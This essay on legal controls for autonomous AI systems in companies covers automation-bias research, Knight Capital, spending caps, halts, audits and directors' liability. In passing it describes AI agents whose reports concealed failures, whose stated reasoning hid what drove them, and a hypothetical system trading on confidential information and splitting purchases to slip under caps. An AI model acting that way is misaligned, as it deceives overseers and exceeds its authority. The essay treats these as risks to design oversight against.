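Supervisors also need a way to pass responsibility back to the board. If a supervisor warns the board in writing that a control is missing, and the board does nothing within a fixed period, the directors should answer for losses that the control would have prevented. Suppose the supervisor in the worked case had asked in the second month for a £5m limit on purchases, and the three directors had read the request but set no limit. The supervisor would still have to explain the following six months of inattention,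 but the liquidator's main claim over the £40m purchase would be against the directors.

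## When a supervisor cannot keep up: limits, delays and records

Even a supervisor with a working stop button and a secure job has to notice which decisions to stop. Experiments suggest that people often miss them even when they are trying. Reading all 600 commitments a day in the worked case would take a large team. A legislature can add rules that work without constant supervision, such as a spending cap enforced by the company's bank. Securities regulators already require controls of this kind for automated trading.

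### Do people catch an AI system's mistakes?

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each did six programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code passed the supplied checks but contained a hidden error. The instructions warned that passing did not guarantee correct code, and participants could read the code, run their own tests or question the agent. They fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). In 79% of the attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. A court should therefore give little weight to a supervisor's sincere belief that a deal was sound.

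In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a task closer to office work. They asked 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants caught 82% of garbled figures and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Overpaying for a business is more like this last kind of error, because every figure in the contract can be accurate even when the price is too high.

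Expertise reduces people's tendency to follow wrong AI suggestions but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

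Researchers call this tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence *automation bias*. The opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2023). Even when an AI system graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated by gender and nationality as one that ignored both. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

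*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. A reviewer who refuses many deals may be refusing the wrong ones, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence of good judgment.

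*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker automation bias, or none, in most studies where experts did realistic tasks from their own field. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites research in which some judges did better than the algorithm advising them. A director who has experience of acquisitions and a week to review one large deal should do better than someone paid £1.95 to check ten tables. But none of these experiments involved a board, so their rates don't reliably predict how often directors would stop a bad purchase.

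Ben Green surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). Green argued that people cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them, so the policies create a false sense of security and help agencies avoid blame for faulty algorithms. Green proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it and produce evidence that any human oversight works.

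Later experiments support Green's warning but also suggest that lawmakers can influence the result. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

### What helps reviewers

Feedback may help. Halfway through the coding study, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, and their success rate with hidden errors then rose from 28% to 51%. Everyone received this feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Programming skill also helped, but experience with AI agents did not.

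An obvious failure made participants more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the agent's code had visibly failed in the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but the pattern is worrying for a company whose system may make thousands of sound purchases between two bad ones.

Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the top 10%, and it had no consistent effect on accuracy. The bonus was tiny compared with what a careless supervisor might owe, so the result does not show that liability is useless. But no penalty can help supervisors recognise an error they do not understand. Participants who were sceptical of AI did better, which is a reason not to choose the director who championed the system to supervise it.

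In the same experiment, participants rejected fewer figures if they had to supply the right figure for each one they rejected, although their overall accuracy did not fall. A law that required written reasons for refusing a deal, but not for approving one, would create a similar temptation to approve, so the law should require reasons for both.

Requiring the AI system to explain its decisions is less promising. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

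Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at it, because constant requests for approval lead them to stop reading what they approve and their skills fade with disuse. They recommend pauses at important points, rotating reviewers, and training people to recognise their own fatigue. They base these recommendations on earlier research and do not test the measures together. A legislature could therefore let companies choose their methods, but require any company that relies on human review to measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

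### Checking 600 commitments a day

If a careful check takes 15 minutes, checking all 600 commitments would mean 150 hours of work a day, which would take about 19 people working eight hours each. The system also works at weekends, so the company would need about 26 people on five-day weeks. At £50,000 each, they would cost £1.3m a year, which may be more than the system saves.

A 2% random sample takes much less time to review. One person can check the 12 commitments in three hours, but the sample will miss any given bad decision 98% of the time. If the reviewer also recognises only 39% of the errors they see, as in the coding study, the chance of catching that decision is below 1%.

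Sampling works better for faults that recur than for single events such as the £40m purchase. If a fault affects 35 commitments a day, a 2% random sample has about a 50% chance of including at least one of them each day, and a chance of more than 99% over a week. A sensible rule would therefore require a person to check every commitment above a set value and a random sample of the rest.

Another method is to review the decisions most likely to be wrong, but the workload varies between systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. One needed people to review 39.2% of its work to reach 76% reliability, while the other needed 29.6%. At 600 commitments a day, that difference would add about 58 checks, or more than 14 hours of work. A regulator therefore cannot work out from a system's accuracy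 alone how many reviewers a company needs.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading firms faced this problem earlier because their software sends orders faster than anyone can read them. On 1 August 2012, software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460m.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US securities regulator, describes how Knight's order-routing software failed. Knight had stopped using one function of the software in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 it moved the code that signalled to this function that an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The new code reused an old switch, which still turned on the abandoned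 function on the eighth server. That function kept buying and selling after the customers' orders were complete.

Staff had several chances to stop the losses. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent employees 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2m limit, but Knight had not linked it to a system that could block orders. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which turned on the old function on those as well.

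The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, already required brokers to have automatic controls against this. The controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would take the firm past preset credit or capital limits, look like duplicates, or have a mistaken price or size. The broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12m and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first enforcement action under the rule.

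The EU has similar requirements. Article 17 of MiFID II, its main law on investment services, requires firms that trade by algorithm to set trading limits and prevent erroneous orders. More detailed EU standards require these firms to have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel every order not yet carried out.

Knight's case shows the risk of relying on a rule just because it exists. The market access rule had applied for a year, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the loss. By mistake, the certificate confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and the chief executive did not notice. But one failure cannot show how often the rule works, because nobody hears about the orders it blocks. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight lost, so other firms probably learned more from the loss than from the penalty.

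### From trading to acquisitions

For board-level decisions too, a limit has to be able to stop a payment, and it should cover the company's total exposure as well as each transaction. A company should retest its AI system after every change, including a new version of the underlying model. It also needs an emergency plan that tells staff to disconnect the system before looking for the fault.

Controls based on price are harder to transfer. Knight's software could compare many orders with the best market price at the time, but a private business has no market price. A legislature could instead require an independent valuation and block any purchase priced more than 20% above it. In the worked case, this would have limited the price to £6m. The rule would fail if the valuer relied on the sellers' forecasts, so the valuer should have to check the important figures independently.

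Losses from strategic decisions take longer to appear than trading losses. A trading firm can see within minutes that it is losing money, but a company that buys a business for £40m could keep showing it at that value in its accounts until someone values it again, even if it is worth less. A trading firm can judge its software on millions of orders, whereas a company that buys two businesses a year may need a decade of results to judge an acquisition system. Limits on size, speed and authority are therefore more useful for strategic decisions than controls triggered by a loss.

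### Spending caps

The company's bank should refuse payments above the spending cap, and the AI system should not hold any password that would let it raise the cap. Writing the cap into the system's instructions is not enough, since the agent Luna lost track of a policy it had written itself.

A system with a cap on its payments can still sign contracts for more than the cap. If it agrees to pay £40m and the bank refuses the payment, the sellers can sue the company for breach of contract. The law therefore also has to limit what the system may sign, and give sellers a way to find out the limit.

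A cap on each transaction encourages the system to split large transactions into smaller ones, as a threshold for human approval does. A cap on total spending avoids this problem unless the allowance renews automatically. With an allowance of £1m a day, the system could spend about £240m in eight months, four times the company's assets. The allowance should renew only after a person has reviewed how the system spent the last one.

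The table assumes that the system spends its whole allowance buying businesses at eight times their value, as in the worked case.

| Cap | Loss | Left for shareholders | Creditors' shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £35m | Nothing | £20m |
| £6m per transaction, with the £40m purchase split into seven | £35m | Nothing | £20m |
| £15m in total between human reviews | £13.1m | £1.9m | None |
| £6m in total between human reviews | £5.25m | £9.75m | None |

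The £15m cap protects creditors because it equals the company's assets minus its debts before the purchase. Even if the system wasted all of it, the remaining assets would still cover the debts. A legislature mainly concerned with creditors could base the cap on this difference, using recent figures because it can shrink quickly.

Routine spending uses up the allowance too. If the 600 daily commitments average £500 each, they cost £300,000 a day and exhaust the £15m allowance in 50 days. The system would then have to stop until someone reviewed its spending, long before eight months had passed. Companies will probably ask to exempt routine purchases, and each exemption creates a category in which the system can spend without limit.

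A spending cap would not have stopped the sale of shares on confidential information, because the sale brought money in. The law would need a separate cap on sales to restrict such trades, and even that would not stop a small illegal one.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period gives people time to object before a decision takes effect. It suits acts that are large or hard to reverse, such as buying a business or closing a factory. The system could negotiate and sign a contract, but the contract would bind the company only after 14 days.

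The effect of a delay depends on what happens if nobody responds. If the £40m purchase went ahead unless a director objected, a 14-day delay would have achieved nothing, because the directors had paid no attention for eight months. If the purchase lapsed unless a director approved it, the rule would in effect ban unreviewed decisions.

A compromise is to notify people outside the board who have money at stake, such as the main lender and the largest shareholders, and let any of them demand a board vote. A bank owed £20m has good reason to read a notice about a £40m purchase. Recipients would have to keep the information confidential and not trade on it. Small suppliers would still depend on someone else to object.

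Delay can be costly if a rival buys the business first, or if the company needs a rescue loan within days. Suppose each delay costs £100,000 on average. Preventing one £35m loss would then cover the cost of 350 delays, or 175 years of delays for a company that makes two acquisitions a year. Delay is much harder to justify for routine business, where a 14-day wait would leave 8,400 commitments pending at any time.

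The law could let a director shorten the period in an emergency if the director records the reasons. The AI system should not have that power, because sellers who want to avoid scrutiny will insist on a quick answer.

### Automatic halts

An automatic halt stops the system when a preset condition occurs. Knight had one for some strategies in one trading group, but not for the software that failed. In an ordinary company, the condition could be a sudden rise in the number of commitments, several payments to connected sellers, or an untested change to the system.

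In the worked case, the most useful trigger for a halt would be a lack of human review. If the system had been required to stop making new commitments whenever 30 days passed without a recorded review, it would have stopped about seven months before the £40m purchase, and the company would still have its £60m. A halt triggered by losses would probably have been useless, because the accounts might not have shown the loss until after the sellers had been paid.

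A director could get around the 30-day rule by clicking a button once a month without reading anything. The company could make this harder by asking the director questions about particular transactions before restarting the 30-day period.

Halts can also do damage. A system that stops entirely may leave wages unpaid or complete only one of two contracts that depend on each other. The law should let a halted system pay existing debts but not make new commitments. Companies should also rehearse halts.

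### Records of what the system did and why

Records can help a liquidator recover a loss, though they do not prevent it. If the logs in the worked case contain messages in which the sellers gave the system false sales figures, the liquidator could sue the sellers for deceit. Recovering the £35m would bring the company's assets back to £60m, enough to pay every creditor. If the logs contain only the price, the date and the word "approved", the liquidator may never find out about the deception.

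A useful log has to include the system's instructions and limits at the time, the documents and messages it received, and the version of the model the company was using. It should also record who opened the file and when. The company should store all this where the system cannot alter it.

An AI system's explanation of its decision may not give the real reason. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and in which agents' reports concealed failures. An investigator can test an explanation by running the decision again with one fact changed. If the system said it decided to buy a company for its customer list, it should be less willing to buy once the investigator removes the list. The same system can give different answers to the same question, so one rerun proves little. The test is impossible if the supplier has withdrawn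 the model, so companies should arrange continued access before they start using it.

Companies also need to keep logs for long enough. The AI Act's six-month minimum would be too short for the worked case, because the company could have deleted the first two months of records before anyone looked. SIMOSO's record-keeping clause sets no period. For large transactions, the ten years that the *Model Articles* require for directors' decisions would be a better minimum.

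### Tracing an act to a legal person

A company's internal logs do not help outsiders identify whose AI system they are dealing with. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a computer system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person validly gave it authority.

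Blycha and colleagues propose an independent registry that links each AI agent to one or more legal persons. Each agent would have machine-readable legal terms, and software would check the agent's acts against them as it operated. The scheme also includes a "legal kill switch", which would end an agent's authority. Software can check whether a payment exceeds £6m much more easily than whether a purchase serves the company's interests, so the scheme is better suited to enforcing limits than directors' duties.

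In the worked case, the sellers already knew which company was buying. But if the registry had also published a £6m spending limit for the system, the sellers would have found it hard to claim they had accepted £40m in good faith.

Registration does not ensure that the person responsible can pay. A company with no assets could register as responsible for an agent that handles millions of pounds. Unregistered agents would also escape the scheme unless banks and suppliers refused to deal with them. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as a limitation and its testing in practice as an open question.

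### Outside audit and suspension

An outside auditor can check whether a company's caps, halts and logs work. Knight's internal reviews are an example of what to avoid. Staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not ask what would happen if the order-routing software malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5m after a trading desk used test data by mistake. It corrected that problem without asking whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

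An auditor of an AI system that decides on acquisitions should try to make it fail. They could offer a copy of the system an overpriced business, give it forged accounts, or divide one purchase into several small ones. The company should not choose the auditor on its own, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to set easy tests.

Two quarterly audits would have taken place during the eight months in the worked case, and either should have found that nobody was reviewing the system. But if the auditor had reported only to the three directors, they might have ignored the report as well. The law should therefore require the auditor to send serious findings to shareholders and a regulator.

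The regulator then needs the power to suspend the system quickly. If a court order took three weeks to obtain, the system could make another 12,600 commitments before it was suspended. A better rule would let the regulator suspend new commitments immediately and let the company challenge the suspension in court within days. The regulator should also be able to tell the company's bank to refuse payments the system starts, since a board that ignores its auditor may ignore a regulator too.

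A mistaken suspension could ruin a sound business that has no staff to take over the work. The regulator should therefore be able to suspend only acquisitions and let routine purchases continue. Most company registrars lack the expertise to judge an AI system, but they can tell whether an audit report is late. If a late report triggered automatic suspension, a company that skipped its first quarterly audit would have lost the power to make the £40m purchase months before the system attempted it. The rule would not stop a company whose auditor filed favourable reports on time without testing anything.

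## Making directors liable

When caps and audits fail to prevent a loss, or the company never adopted them, someone has to try to recover the money. The directors are an obvious target, because they chose the AI system and owed the company a duty of care. But if the system acted alone, the directors did nothing at the time of the loss, so a claimant has to find fault with something they did earlier or failed to do.

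### Who sues, and over what

The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue, or a liquidator does after insolvency. Shareholders can sometimes sue on the company's behalf in a *derivative* action, but any money they win goes to the company. Whoever sues must show that the directors owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss.

Directors can face a claim for deploying an AI system carelessly, for instance by giving it a mandate with no price limit, or for failing to monitor it. They can also face a claim for approving a bad purchase that it recommended, but only if a director took part in the decision.

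Delaware makes derivative actions hard to start. A shareholder who has not asked the board to sue must show that too few directors could judge the claim impartially. In a Delaware court opinion about a company with eight directors, the shareholder had to raise a reasonable doubt about the impartiality of at least four. On a board of three, the number would be two.

Insolvency removes this obstacle. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* explains that after Teligent went bankrupt, the company itself sued its former directors. The court then applied an easier test, requiring only that the claim be reasonably conceivable.

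### How Delaware protects directors

Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* distinguishes the care Delaware law expects of directors from the test its courts apply when someone sues them. Courts review most decisions under the business judgment rule, which means they do not second-guess an informed, good-faith decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. A claimant who alleges carelessness usually has to prove gross negligence.

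The business judgment rule protects directors only if they took reasonable care to inform themselves before acting, according to Mondaq. It can therefore cover the choice to deploy an AI system. A board that read test results, compared suppliers and set spending limits made an informed decision, even if the system later failed. But the rule covers only decisions, so it does not protect directors who stopped paying attention for eight months.

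#### Can an AI system be an expert "person"?

Section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, as quoted in *AI In The C-Suite* (2026), protects directors who rely in good faith on an outside expert, provided that the expert was selected with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the person's expert competence.

An AI system is not a "person", however carefully a company selects it. Mondaq concludes that directors have to rely on the humans who use the AI and validate its output. The board's protection is therefore much weaker if it knows that a finance director forwarded the system's valuation without checking it. Matera (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) likewise argues that the section does not protect blind reliance.

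Amending section 141(e) to include AI systems would help directors who read an AI system's advice and then decide, but it would do little for those who let the system decide, because the section covers information that directors use in performing their own duties. In the worked case, the directors received no information about the £40m purchase before it happened.

#### The duty to monitor

Delaware deals with inattentive directors through the *Caremark* doctrine, named after a 1996 judgment. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), directors breach their duty if they fail to establish a reasonable system for reporting information to them, or if they have one but consciously fail to monitor it or respond to warning signs. Both kinds of breach require bad faith, so carelessness is not enough.

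A recent case against Boeing's directors shows how hard it is to hold directors liable. In January 2024 a door plug separated from a Boeing jet in flight, and shareholders alleged that the board had ignored warnings about manufacturing and safety. The court dismissed the claims in August 2026. According to Boeing's lawyers, writing on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, it held that directors are not liable under *Caremark* if they reasonably believe they are fulfilling their oversight duties. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) adds that a decision that looks bad in hindsight is not, by itself, evidence of bad faith.

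Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) report in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had decided a *Caremark* claim about AI by May 2026. Matera argues on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that directors who use AI to monitor their company need not understand how the model works internally, but must make a good-faith effort to design, validate and supervise the monitoring system, taking its limitations into account.

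If courts treat a system that makes acquisitions the same way, a board is probably safe if it receives a mediocre monthly report on the system's purchases, but is at risk if it receives none. The doctrine therefore gives directors a reason to set up some reporting, but little reason to make it good.

#### Exculpation clauses

Section 102(b)(7) of the same statute lets a company's certificate of incorporation remove directors' liability for damages for breaching the duty of care. Delaware began allowing these clauses in 1986, a year after its Supreme Court held directors liable for approving a merger too hastily. In a case LexBlog describes, such a clause left the shareholder with only a bad-faith *Caremark* claim.

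Under such a clause, directors who are grossly negligent in deploying an AI system, but act in good faith, pay no damages. The clause cannot protect officers from claims by the company itself, so a chief executive who installed the system may be more exposed to liability than the directors who approved it.

### How Australia differs

Section 180(1) of Australia's *Corporations Act 2001* requires directors to show the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position. The companies regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), can enforce this duty by seeking fines and disqualification, so a case can proceed even if the board is unwilling to sue its own members. Australian companies cannot exempt directors from liability to the company, and section 232 of the UK *Companies Act 2006* voids such exemptions.

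Australia also has a business judgment rule, in section 180(2), but it applies only if directors make the judgment in good faith and for a proper purpose, have no material personal interest in it, inform themselves as far as they reasonably believe appropriate, and rationally believe that the judgment serves the company's best interests. On current authority, the directors must prove that they met these conditions.

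In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, considers it extremely doubtful that a director who simply adopts an AI system's recommendation could use this defence. The director must personally hold the rational belief, and an earlier court required a decision that the director had consciously made. If nobody can tell how the system reached its answer, the director may have no reasoning to show the court.

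Section 189 presumes that a director's reliance on employees, professional advisers and certain others was reasonable, provided the director assessed the information independently. Bell doubts that this guarantees a defence for directors who rely on AI output, because the listed advisers are people. It is also unclear how a director could independently assess advice without knowing the data or reasoning behind it. An expert may use AI, but the director may then need grounds to believe the expert uses it competently.

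### Two Australian judgments from 2026

In 2026 Australian courts commented on directors' use of AI in two cases. Neither case concerned an autonomous decision, and liability did not depend on a rule about AI in either case.

#### *ASIC v Bekier*

Star Entertainment, a listed casino operator, did business with Suncity, which brought high-spending gamblers to Star's casinos. ASIC sued Star's chief executive, its chief legal and risk officer, and seven non-executive directors over their handling of money-laundering and other risks.

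In March 2026 the Federal Court found the two executives in breach of section 180(1) and dismissed the case against all seven non-executives. ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, mishandled a report by the accounting firm KPMG on weaknesses in Star's controls. He also failed to manage the risks from Suncity and to tell the board properly about gamblers' misuse of Chinese bank cards. The legal chief, Paula Martin, failed to inform the board properly about the risks from Suncity and was involved in misleading Star's bank about the cards.

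The court later fined Bekier A$700,000 and Martin A$400,000, and disqualified them from managing companies for six and seven years, according to Bright Law's *Financial Services and Credit Case Notes June 2026* (2026). ASIC did not appeal against the ruling on the non-executives.

AI came up because the directors argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when important papers arrived minutes before it began. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Justice Lee rejected this argument because a board can control what information it receives. He suggested that AI, used openly and in a principled way, could help directors handle the volume of material.

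But he also warned against replacing careful reading with AI summaries, in a passage quoted in Fasken's *AI in the Boardroom* (2026). He wrote that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment", and thought it prudent for boards to adopt formal AI policies.

These remarks are *obiter*, meaning they were not needed to decide the case and do not bind later courts. Shadow AI Watch points out that the findings against the two executives would have been the same without them. The judgment therefore does not establish that a director who relies on an AI summary breaches the duty of care. Neely (2026), in *AI in the boardroom*, describes the case as a finding against a casino board, but the court found only one director in breach, the chief executive.

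Bell recounts that Justice Lee also restated the rule that directors may rely on managers' judgment, information and advice without verifying it, unless they know, or should know, of a reason not to. This part of the judgment has drawn less notice but may matter more for autonomous decisions. If courts let directors rely on AI systems in the same way, the rule would help protect a board that had heard of no problems with its system. Courts have good reason not to, because the law can hold a manager personally liable for hiding a problem from the board, as it did at Star, but it cannot hold an AI system liable.

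#### *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*

The New South Wales Supreme Court decided this case, also known as *In the matter of Lanmar (No 2)*, in July 2026. Lanmar was a defence consultancy with about 40 employees. Its three directors, Drew Landes, Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor, each controlled a company that owned a third of Lanmar's shares.

Drebber and O'Connor became unhappy with Landes's work and asked ChatGPT what to do. Cole and Cooper write in *When artificial intelligence and the law collide* that its plan treated Landes as an employee, although he was a director and controlled a third of the company. Some of the steps, such as diverting business to companies without Landes, could have breached Drebber and O'Connor's own duties as directors. Neely reports that ChatGPT also cited a clause that was not in Lanmar's constitution.

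Over several months, the two directors hired staff without Landes, shut him out of a large tender and told the company's bankers not to speak to him. Landes's company sued under section 232 of the *Corporations Act 2001*, which protects shareholders from oppressive or unfair treatment. Justice Black held that it was oppressive to exclude Landes without a reasonable offer to buy the shares his company held, and to stop the dividends. He accepted that the other two directors had probably believed Landes was underperforming. He rejected both sides' expert valuations, so he could not order the two directors to buy the shares, and instead appointed a receiver to sell the whole company.

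The Lawyer Mag's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm* reports the judge's remark that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" on Australian company law. But the oppression lay in how the two directors treated Landes, and it would have been just as unlawful if a friend had suggested the plan. The case confirms that following an AI system's advice is no defence, but it does not make using one a breach of duty.

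### Should the standard change?

Board Agenda reports a proposal by Maria Lucia Passador and Maria Lillà Montagnani of Bocconi University to rewrite the business judgment rule in Europe. Their "BJR 2.0" would protect only directors who engage critically with AI tools, demand traceable outputs and record why they relied on them. Directors would have to understand the system well enough to question it and check that it serves the company's purposes, but they would not need to write code.

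Courts defer to directors partly because directors know the business better than judges do. A director who cannot explain why the AI system chose a target lacks that advantage, so Passador and Montagnani are right that the usual reason for deference is missing. However, a board could satisfy their test with paperwork. A consultant could sell every board the same ten-page "rationale for reliance", and a court would struggle to tell it from real thought. Evidence that the board tested the system, found faults and changed the system's limits would be more persuasive.

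In Delaware, the proposal would also have less effect than it seems. Directors who lost the protection of the business judgment rule would still be covered by their company's exculpation clause, so most of them would pay nothing.

#### When the system is better than the person checking it

An opposing argument is that extra checking becomes pointless once an AI system makes better decisions than any human checking it. Bell quotes Martin Petrin's prediction that a single program will eventually replace the board and outperform today's human-led management. If he is right, a less able human reviewer would add cost and might add errors by rejecting good decisions.

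Suppose a system gets 2% of its purchases wrong. A reviewer catches 39% of the bad ones, as in the coding experiment described earlier, but also blocks 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 purchases, the reviewer stops about 8 bad ones and 49 good ones. Review is worthwhile only if the average bad purchase costs more than six times what the average good one earns. That could easily be true of a £40m acquisition, but it is unlikely to be true of an order for office chairs.

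The argument can justify leaving many individual decisions unchecked, but somebody still has to establish that the system as a whole is better, and check again after each new version and each new trick by sellers.

#### A duty to use AI

Some writers think directors may eventually owe a duty to use AI. Floris Mertens, whose work Board Agenda described in 2023, argues that the duty to be well informed could become a duty to rely on AI output, because AI may analyse some data better than people can. Mertens expects this only where a decision rests on data analysis. Patrick O'Malley, quoted by Bell, goes further and suggests that courts will increasingly ask whether directors used every generative AI tool that could have added value.

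Bell thinks a duty to consult all the information AI can reach may be too prescriptive, since boards often decide under time pressure. In his view, a board should instead ask whether it has enough reliable information, though he accepts that consulting AI may increasingly help directors defend decisions that involve large volumes of data. His test is easier to apply, because a court can judge what the directors knew without deciding which of dozens of AI products they should have bought.

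A duty to consult AI would not require directors to follow its advice, much less let it act alone. But directors who consult a system and reject its advice create evidence against themselves if the advice turns out to be right. If they follow bad advice, a claimant will accuse them of relying on it blindly. A statute that encourages boards to use AI should therefore protect directors who record sensible reasons for rejecting the system's advice.

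### The £40m purchase

In the worked case, three parties have lost money, but only the company has a claim against the directors.

| Who lost | Loss | Claim against the directors |
|---|---|---|
| The company | £35m | Its own claim, which the liquidator brings |
| Shareholders | £15m | None of their own; paid only after creditors have recovered their £20m |
| Creditors | £20m | None of their own; they share what the liquidator recovers |

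The shareholders' and creditors' losses add up to the company's £35m loss, so the directors would pay twice if shareholders and creditors also claimed separately. Unlike Landes, the shareholders cannot complain of unfair treatment, because the purchase harmed them all equally.

Directors must sometimes consider creditors' interests, but before the purchase the company had £15m more than it owed, so that duty probably did not yet apply. Section 214 of the UK's Insolvency Act 1986 could also make directors pay if they let a company keep trading when they ought to have seen that it could not avoid insolvent liquidation. It could cover losses the system added after the purchase, but not the purchase itself.

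The liquidator could sue the directors over how they monitored the system or over their decision to deploy it. A monitoring claim faces the causation problem already described, but it is much stronger if there are records of the system overpaying for smaller businesses in earlier months, because a director who checked them would have had a reason to stop it.

The liquidator may have a better claim over how the directors deployed the system. If they set no limit on the price it could pay, the liquidator can argue that a reasonable board would have had the bank block any payment above, say, £6m, which would have prevented the loss. The directors could reply that few companies used such limits when the board adopted the system, so expert evidence on normal practice would matter.

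The liquidator has no claim over the purchase decision, because no director made it. If the liquidator wins a claim over the AI system's deployment or monitoring and the directors have £1m between them, creditors recover about 2p more for each pound owed, plus whatever the directors' insurance pays.

If this were a Delaware company with an exculpation clause, the deployment claim would fail unless the directors had acted in bad faith. A bankruptcy trustee, the American equivalent of the liquidator, would have to argue under *Caremark* that the board made no good-faith attempt to set up any reporting system. Eight months without a review is useful evidence, but Delaware courts have mostly applied the doctrine to breaches of law and are reluctant to extend it to ordinary business risks, as in the 2009 *Citigroup* decision. The system's sale of shares on confidential information fits the doctrine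 better than the overpriced purchase does. However, that sale saved the company £1m, so there is no loss to claim unless the company has to pay a fine or compensation.

### Where liability fails

Suppose the directors had tested the system on past deals, reviewed it every month and set a £40m limit because they were planning one large acquisition. Suppose also that the sellers had deceived the system with a method no expert had seen before. The company would still have lost £35m and the creditors £20m, but the directors would have breached no duty. The result would be the same if the sellers had deceived a careful human manager. A legislature that wants someone to pay in such cases needs a rule that does not depend on the directors' fault.

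Exculpation is easier to fix. Delaware could amend section 102(b)(7) so that it no longer protects directors who fail to supervise a system that can commit the company without live human review. Directors would still be protected for ordinary business mistakes, but they could be personally liable for damages if they neglected the system.

Proving a claim is slow and expensive. The first *Caremark* case to reach trial, against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell Creameries, took more than ten years to do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026). Shareholders usually build these cases from internal documents obtained under section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, 2026). If the board never discussed the AI system, there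 may be few such documents. Bongiorno and colleagues add that monitoring is harder when nobody can tell why a system behaved as it did.

AI can also leave unusually good evidence. In *Fortis Advisors v Krafton*, a Delaware contract dispute, the chief executive of a video game publisher asked ChatGPT how the company could avoid paying up to $250m to the sellers of a studio it had bought. eDiscovery Today's *ChatGPT’s Recommendations Key in Defendant’s Strategy to Take Over Plaintiff Company* (2026) reports that the court found the publisher had followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations, and ordered it to reinstate the studio's chief executive. Bell notes that the publisher's chief executive had deleted the chat logs, but the other side still used ChatGPT's output against him at trial.

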